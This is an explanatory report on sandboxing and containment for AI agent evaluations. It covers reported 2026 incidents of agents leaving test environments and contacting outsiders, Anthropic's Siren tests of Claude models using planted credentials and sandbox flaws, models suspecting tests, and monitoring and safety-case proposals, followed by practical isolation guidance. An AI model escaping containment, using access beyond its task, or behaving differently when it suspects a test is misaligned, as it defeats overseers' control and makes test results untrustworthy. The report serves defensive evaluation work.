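| Influence the outside world, for example by making copies of itself | Partly. An agent in AISI's test contacted strangers, but none of these incidents is known to have involved a model copying itself. |
| Keep similar systems in existence | The incidents provide no clear evidence of this. |

Anthropic says that in the three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. So the premises that current systems meet mostly concern completing a task, and the evidence for self-preservation is much weaker. But the argument requires only a model that tries to pass its test and can find a previously unknown flaw. Such models now exist, whether or not they count as AGI.

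Today's sandboxes run only the model's commands, not the model itself, so one part of Babcock and colleagues' 2016 analysis is out of date. They imagined the AGI running inside the container, where it might even exploit a bug in its own code by "thinking" about a particular number.

Their list of requirements has held up better. A container should prevent unexpected communication, keep logs out of the system's control, leave nothing behind for the next test and isolate tests that run at the same time. OpenAI's shared package store did not meet the last requirement. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) argued that containment concepts were too undeveloped for practical use, but platforms such as METR's Hawk now use several of them.

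Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that would hold even if the AGI turned out to be much more intelligent than expected, which is close to the engineers' position. They thought no existing mechanism was enough alone, so they proposed several layers of defence, with detectors that would let developers shut the system down. Their design still requires some knowledge of the model, because they thought the rules on whom an AGI may talk to should depend on how intelligent its developers believe it is. A clever one might persuade someone to let it out.

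### What Siren measures

O'Rahilly and Kaviani's Siren evaluation, which Anthropic published in November 2026, tests what a model does when the sandbox has already failed. The researchers built 26 sandboxes with five common tools. According to Infobae, these ranged from light separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox had one misconfiguration or publicly known flaw. The researchers made it easy to find because they wanted to measure whether Claude would use it, not whether Claude had the skill to find it.

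In each scenario, Claude gets a routine system administration job. Some jobs can't be finished without leaving the sandbox. There is bait outside that would help, such as an important file, a login credential or a service that imitates the internet. The instructions may include a request to search thoroughly or a reminder that the job is urgent, but they never include permission to leave. A second sandbox with no internet connection surrounds the whole test.

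The researchers tested six Claude models in more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. They recorded whether the model looked outside or tried to, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow, which they call misaligned use.

According to the French technology site Clubic, the four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6 to 1.6%. That rate was higher for two earlier models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command because it interpreted the task as allowing this.

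Press reports sometimes confuse the two measures. For example, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1.6% as the share of cases in which recent models tried to get out, but they tried far more often. A researcher who needs a model to stay inside should use the higher figure, because even a look outside can expose a secret or spoil a test.

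Siren gives the best evidence so far that a model's behavior matters. Mythos 5 misused what it found at least 16 times as often as any of the four recent models, although the sandboxes had the same kinds of flaw. A competent team would have fixed all of the planted flaws beforehand, but they stand in for the ones a team doesn't know about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports Kaviani's view that models will keep finding new weaknesses even as companies strengthen their systems.

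### The effect of stating the rules

The researchers then told Claude about its sandbox and gave it six rules. For example, Claude must not read the host's files outside its workspace or use credentials that aren't part of the task. If the task needs access Claude doesn't have, it must stop and report this. With these instructions, the models reached outside 68 to 96% less often. The recent models did so in at most about 2% of scenarios, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter.

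Any evaluation team can easily copy this measure, unless the test is meant to show what the model does without being told the limits. It also suggests that much of the original behaviour came from unclear limits, since a model told to search thoroughly may reasonably look in places that nobody has forbidden.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a tool for reporting flaws to the people in charge of the sandbox. This lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic also tried a filter that checks each command before it runs. With the rules, the reporting tools and the filter together, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. These last figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers had tuned the filter on the same episodes. The measures also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points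 on tasks they could have done without leaving the sandbox.

### Why Siren's figures are not real-world rates

Anthropic warns that the results are not an estimate of how often Claude leaves a sandbox in ordinary use, where such easy ways out are presumably rare. But a lab may run an agent hundreds of thousands of times, so even a much lower rate could produce some escapes.

The models also often suspected a test. The four recent models raised the possibility in their reasoning in 43 to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 at 67%, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The models that behaved best were also the most suspicious, and Anthropic can't tell whether they stayed inside because they suspected a test or because of their training. If suspicion was the reason, they might misbehave more in real work.

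O'Rahilly, by contrast, has said that other experiments at Anthropic indicate that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real. The July incidents that Anthropic disclosed only partly fit this. The newest model involved stopped when it realised its target was real, but an older one sometimes carried on after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet.

Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully account for Mythos 5.2's result. Until someone can explain why a model behaves well, its good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in a different setting. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began to use a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't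 captured, and the company had to suspend access.

Anthropic says teams must still configure and patch their sandboxes rather than rely on the model's good behavior, because rules and filters only make an escape less likely.

### Adding a person who approves each action

AISI's July incident shows why METR recommends live human approval for high-risk runs. The agent sent a malicious contribution to an open-source project over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately allowed, so nothing blocked it. Someone reading the command before it ran could have refused it.

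Approval can also make up for a weaker sandbox. If a task needs a GPU and must run in an ordinary container, METR suggests either replacing the missing kernel boundary with tighter monitoring, no internet access and human approval, or using a dedicated machine.

However, people are unreliable reviewers. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that users who get constant approval requests may start approving risky actions without reading them. A reviewer may also miss the purpose of a command that looks routine. People can realistically review every action in a few dangerous runs, but hardly in an evaluation with 1,200 agents.

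### Safety cases that include containment

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed combining several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years. OpenAI applied the idea to a stage before deployment, training by reinforcement learning.

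The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal's three parts:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Developers should also track how often it recognises a test, and set a level at which they stop.
- Containment should cover the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model can contact. Developers should attack all of these with versions of the model taken from the training run, once they have checked that this is safe.
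- Monitoring should detect harmful actions while they happen, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Agents must not be able to alter the records.

Containment tests, evidence of alignment and monitoring support one another. A containment test shows whether the current model can escape, but a later version may be more capable. Evidence of alignment suggests that the model is less likely to try to escape, though this evidence can be misleading if the model recognises tests. Monitoring can catch an attempt that occurs despite both, provided somebody acts in time.

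OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. But it also says that OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. The company now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. On this view, isolation matters most when researchers know least about the model, which is also when a hidden flaw in the sandbox would be most dangerous.

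Some evidence suggests that monitoring would have helped. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system, so the replay was an easy test. The real escape through name lookups in September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

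Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that this can work for long. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he accepts monitoring as an extra defence, but not as a lasting answer to a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions and is getting better at it. He was more positive about the safety-case proposal, writing in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, though perhaps still not enough.

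OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't apply to models that staff or customers already use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If models build and guard a lab's sandboxes, the lab will have to know how those models behave before it can trust the isolation.

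## What stricter isolation costs, and which experiments need it

A team that can't predict how a model will behave could run every experiment at its strictest level. METR comes close to this policy, telling researchers to use its strict level "for any eval that can run this way" and keeping the standard level for tasks that can't. AISI instead lets each evaluation's owners choose. Which policy is better depends on the drawbacks of stricter isolation and on how well the owners choose.

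### Start-up time, memory and speed

Firecracker microVMs boot in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to Ghosh. Docker took about 0.26 seconds to run a trivial command in Wang and Zheng's tests for Sandlock. These figures come from different machines and measure slightly different things, so they don't show which is faster. Either delay is negligible in an hour-long evaluation.

Preparing the image can take much longer than booting. Ghosh's end-to-end test, which downloads an image, boots a microVM and runs 13 checks, takes 28.5 seconds. On METR's platform, the first Kata sandbox to use a large image on a new machine can take a few minutes to start, because the image has to go onto the virtual machine's own disk. Later ones start normally.

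gVisor adds its cost while the program runs. A long calculation should lose little speed, but a program that opens thousands of small files makes far more system calls for the Sentry to handle. In return, gVisor is less demanding about hardware. Kubernetes notes that it doesn't need nested virtualization, the ability to run one virtual machine inside another, which many rented cloud machines lack.

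Virtual machines also use memory less flexibly. An ordinary container with no limit can use whatever memory its host has spare, but METR warns that a Nitro Sandbox can't exceed its allocation even briefly. If the researcher doesn't specify an amount, a service normally gets 2 GiB of memory and half a processor. A compiler that needs 3 GiB for ten seconds will fail unless the researcher has requested 3 GiB for the whole run. With Kata, the host counts its own cache for the virtual machine's disk towards the memory limit, so a program that writes heavily to disk can cause the host to kill the whole virtual machine.

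METR has also measured how much Kata's record-keeping slows programs down. With half a processor, a loop started about 35 programs a second, one after another, on the lockdown network and about 410 on the open network, where programs don't wait for the recorder. Eight loops running at once started a total of about 190 programs a second on the lockdown network and 360 on the open one, and 64 loops ran equally fast on both. Both settings use Kata, so the figures measure the slowdown from recording, not from using a virtual machine instead of a container.

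The slowdown can decide whether a model passes a test. Suppose a build script starts 3,000 small programs in sequence and the harness allows 60 seconds. At METR's measured rates, the starts alone would take about 7 seconds on the open network and 86 seconds in lockdown, so a correct solution that passes on the open network would time out in lockdown.

The limit of about 8 GiB on a Kata machine's traffic also covers command output and files copied in or out. A language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so an agent couldn't download one during a run. METR advises putting large datasets and model weights in the image beforehand.

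### What breaks, and how it changes a score

Most of METR's tasks run at the strict level without changes. The exceptions tend to fail in recognisable ways:

| What the task needs | What goes wrong | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A graphics card | METR's platform refuses to start the task on any hardened runtime | Allow an ordinary container for that service and keep the other strict controls |
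| A browser that builds its own sandbox | The browser's sandbox fails in a Nitro Sandbox | Use gVisor |
| 32-bit programs | They fail on Kata and in a normal Nitro Sandbox | Use the Nitro version that supports them |
| A debugger attached to a running program | A Nitro Sandbox allows it only for programs that the debugger started | Start the program from the debugger |
| Downloads from several hosts | Any host missing from the allowlist is unreachable | List every host, including those that store the files |
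| A port scan of internet hosts | Every port looks open in a Nitro Sandbox that reaches the internet without a network card | Use gVisor in a separate run |

Downloads often involve more hosts than a researcher expects. In METR's example, an allowlist that includes Hugging Face's main address still blocks downloads unless it also includes the two hosts that deliver the files. An agent whose download is blocked may conclude that the file doesn't exist, or waste its budget looking for another source.

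The port scan is a harder problem because it gives wrong results without visibly failing. A port is a numbered entry point for network connections, and attackers scan a machine's ports to learn which services it runs. METR's proxy accepts each connection before it reaches the destination, so the scan lists services that aren't there. A model could choose a sensible attack based on that list and still score zero.

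Even small incompatibilities can affect a comparison between models. Two of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 still failed under gVisor after Tencent's fixes, so a perfect model would have scored about 98%. The lost points make little difference to a model scoring 40%, but they matter when two strong models are one or two points apart and their developers used different sandboxes.

Timeouts can lower scores, and they can also cause a command to take effect more than once. AISI explains that Inspect lets a sandbox retry a timed-out command up to twice, unless the tool's author turns this off. If the first attempt had already added a line to a file, the retry may add it again. A slower sandbox causes more timeouts, which makes this more likely.

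Researchers also have to decide how to count runs that the sandbox ended. Inspect reports expected errors, such as a missing file permission, to the model so that it can try something else. Unexpected errors end the attempt, and Inspect marks it as an error. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, while dropping them may raise the score, because heavy tasks are most likely to exhaust a virtual machine's memory. Publishing the number of errors alongside the score lets readers judge the effect.

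Comparisons between models and people have a similar weakness. METR has people attempt some tasks over a remote login, which the strict level blocks. Human attempts therefore run at the standard level, though a researcher can still put them on a hardened runtime. If the model works under strict limits and the person doesn't, the sandbox may account for part of the difference in their results.

### One strict default or a level for each experiment

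AISI publishes a protocol that helps researchers decide, case by case, how strict a sandbox should be on each of the three axes. It also covers how to set up the chosen sandbox with Docker, Kubernetes or Proxmox.

This approach suits the variety of AISI's work. AISI says some of its evaluations require agents to browse documentation, use code repositories or deal with hostile web content. These evaluations need a connection to services outside AISI's control, but they don't require weak isolation of the host. Anthropic also built a different containment architecture for each of its three main agent products because they have different audiences.

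Deciding isolation case by case requires somebody to decide correctly every time. METR's platform, which builds on AISI's Inspect, reduces the number of decisions by having the researcher set one level for a whole run, which can include many tasks. The researcher can raise a single task from standard to strict, but the platform rejects attempts to lower one. A task that can't run at strict has to go into a separate run, where the exception is easy to see.

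This rule covers the isolation level but not network access, so a task marked strict can have full internet access while the rest of its run has none. A task's own settings also replace most of the run's other isolation settings, so a researcher who gives one task access to an extra host may accidentally drop the requirement that it run without root. METR advises preferring strict, but a run that doesn't specify a level gets standard unless the platform's operator has changed the default.

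Strict defaults can also discourage people from using sandboxes. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The obstacles they reported included setting up the environment and sharing files. Prasakis recruited them informally through his own network, a startup community and his university, so the percentage is a rough estimate. The problem is probably worst among researchers working alone on a laptop, who can skip the sandbox, whereas the operator of a shared platform can make it part of every run.

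The evidence supports making strict kernel isolation the default and deciding network access separately. Most tasks run the same whichever kernel they use, so a strict default causes little disruption and protects researchers who forget to choose. The network access a task needs depends on its purpose. Most of the harm in 2026 came through open or poorly controlled networks, so each grant of network access should require a justification.

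### Scoring short Python answers

In a benchmark such as HumanEval, the model writes a short function and never gets a command line. The code is much more likely to be faulty than hostile, so a Docker container with no network, no privileges and firm limits on time and memory is enough, provided the host holds nothing valuable.

Speed is a poor reason to settle for restricted Python when running HumanEval. Each container adds about 0.26 seconds, so using a separate one for each of the 164 problems adds about 43 seconds. With 200 answers to each problem, the added time would be about 2.4 hours, or 18 minutes at best if eight containers start at a time. The harness should keep the expected answers outside the container and check the output there, so that the code can't alter its own result.

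This choice assumes that nothing rewards the model for cheating. If the team uses reinforcement learning, code that tampers with the tests could also earn a reward, so the team should move to gVisor, as Tencent did, and inspect some passing answers by hand.

### A coding task that needs packages

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a Python project and run the project's tests. If the researcher knows which packages the project uses, the best solution is to install them in the image and turn the network off. Inspect has an option for this, which uses only images that are already on the machine or can be fetched at the start, and reports any missing image before any test item runs.

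gVisor is a sensible boundary for such a task. Tencent's comparison covered tens of thousands of coding cases and found almost no loss after its fixes. Kata's lockdown network would be a worse choice for a project whose build starts many programs in sequence.

The main assumption is that the researcher can list the packages beforehand. If choosing them is part of the test, the sandbox needs a proxy that permits downloads only from the package index. When the task is to fix a bug, the index may also contain a newer release of the same project with the fix, and the agent could download it. The researcher can prevent this with a private copy of the index that stops at a date before the fix was released. Each run should have its own copy, with no internet access.

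A graphics card would change the choice too. The task would then need an ordinary container, preferably on a machine used for nothing else.

### An alignment test with planted secrets

Some alignment tests leave a tempting secret, such as a cloud access key, where an agent will find it during routine work, to see whether the agent uses it without permission. Researchers should expect some attempts to cross boundaries, so a microVM without internet access is a reasonable minimum. The microVM also runs a real Linux kernel, whereas gVisor's substitute is easy to recognise and might make the agent suspect a test.

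The secrets must be fake, and the services they give access to should be imitations inside the same sandbox. Researchers can then see what the agent would have done with the secrets, and nothing real is at risk.

File permissions need particular care because they determine what counts as a violation. An agent may run commands under a limited account but read files through a separate tool. AISI warns that if the tool's author doesn't specify an account, Inspect uses the sandbox's default, which may be root. The agent could then read a protected secret with an ordinary request, and the researchers might record a breach that their own tool allowed.

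Extra hardening can also spoil an evaluation. Inspect normally installs some of its tools as root and hides them from the agent. If the whole sandbox runs without root, the agent can read the folder that contains them, according to METR, and the contents may reveal that it is being evaluated.

This choice of sandbox depends on the secrets being fake. A stronger sandbox won't make a test with a real key safe, because whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the model and into the logs. If the instructions encourage the agent to break out, the test needs the same isolation as a cyber test.

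### A cyber test with safeguards off

An experiment needs full production isolation if a strong model has to attack a practice network and its developer has switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. METR requires that agents in cyber evaluations can't reach the public internet or the surrounding infrastructure unless the agreed scope explicitly includes them.

The practice targets and all attack tools should be inside the isolated network before the run begins. Each container should run inside a hardened virtual machine, as in AISI's escape benchmark. The host should be a dedicated physical machine with no credentials, and a person should watch the run and be able to stop it. A test that includes Windows machines needs full virtual machines, such as those AISI runs on Proxmox, because microVM systems like Firecracker mainly run Linux.

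The researchers should also solve the exercise themselves in the finished sandbox. This checks that the targets have started, port scans are accurate and the exercise can be solved. It is also a safety measure, because several of the agents that left their test environments in 2024 and 2026 had been given tasks that were broken or seemed impossible.

The choice depends on everything the agent needs fitting inside the sandbox. If the agent has to reach a live system, the system's owner must agree first, the proxy should allow access only to that system, and a person should approve each action. If the agent needs open internet access, the safest option is to redesign the test or leave the model's safeguards on. The choice also depends on the model being unable to break the hypervisor. Nobody can prove this, so the host should be a machine the team is willing to lose.

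### Checking the sandbox before a run

A label such as "gVisor" or "strict" doesn't show that a sandbox works as intended. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends writing down specific claims and collecting evidence for each one. A claim about resource limits, for example, needs a test that tries to exceed them. Most claims need one test that forbidden actions fail and another that permitted actions work, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the first test and still ruin the experiment.

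| Claim | Should fail | Should work |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network | Fetching a harmless public page, by name and by numerical address | Fetching a page from every permitted host |
| Separation from other systems | Contacting another run or the cloud's credential service | Contacting the task's own services |
| Limited files | Reading a dummy secret or changing a read-only file | Reading the task's files and saving work |
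| Limited resources | Exceeding the memory, disk, process or time limit | Running a known correct solution |
| Fresh start | Finding a marker file left by the previous run | Collecting the results of this run |

The researcher should run these checks from inside the sandbox, with the same account and tools the agent will have. Any tool that runs outside the sandbox needs a separate check. On METR's platform, the researcher should also confirm which runtime each container received, because at the standard level a container normally gets no kernel boundary if the task's author defined it without naming a runtime.

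A failed request doesn't prove that the sandbox blocked it. The website may be down, or the sandbox may lack the program that makes the request. Successfully fetching the same page from outside the sandbox at the same moment rules out an outage, and successfully fetching a page on a permitted host from inside rules out a missing program. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* advises against accepting a single failed request as proof of isolation. A filter may block a web page but still let DNS lookups leave the sandbox.

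A lookup or connection can also appear to succeed without any traffic reaching the destination. Kata's lockdown network answers name lookups with placeholder addresses, and some of METR's proxies accept a connection before the destination has accepted it. The test should therefore check for a reply from the destination itself. The best destination is a server the researcher controls, because its records show whether anything arrived, including name lookups if it handles those too.

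METR recommends doing one small run after the individual checks and before a large run. The researcher can read the logs for failed connections and confirm that the known solution gets full marks. Inspect can leave its sandboxes in place when a run ends so that the researcher can look inside them. Its trace logs list commands that timed out or never finished.

Updates to the image, the proxy or the runtime can reopen a path that was closed, so the checks need repeating after each update. Ghosh's 13 checks run automatically in under half a minute, so a team could run a similar set before every evaluation.
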